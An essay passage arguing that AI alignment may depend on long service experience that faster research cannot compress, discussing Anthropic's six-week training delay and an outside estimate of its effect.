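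If alignment depends on service experience instead, faster research can't entirely replace time. Some faults appear only after long use or in unusual situations. Testing a hundred copies of Mars Observer side by side would still have taken 11 months to show how much vapour had leaked, unless engineers had already known about the leak and found a way to speed it up. Similarly, running more copies of a model won't quickly show how it behaves after a year of work in a company whose staff have come to trust it. A simulation could imitate that year, but engineers would have to guess which parts of it mattered.

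AI companies have begun to make some time for this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in its December response that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

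The delay could help more than that estimate suggests if alignment depends mainly on theory and experiment, because researchers can use all six weeks and AI can speed up their work. But if engineers need experience of weaker models in ordinary use, the estimate implies that the delay gives them only two or three extra days before dangerous models arrive. Problems in ordinary use can take much longer than that to come to light, as Anthropic's January incident did, at about seven months.
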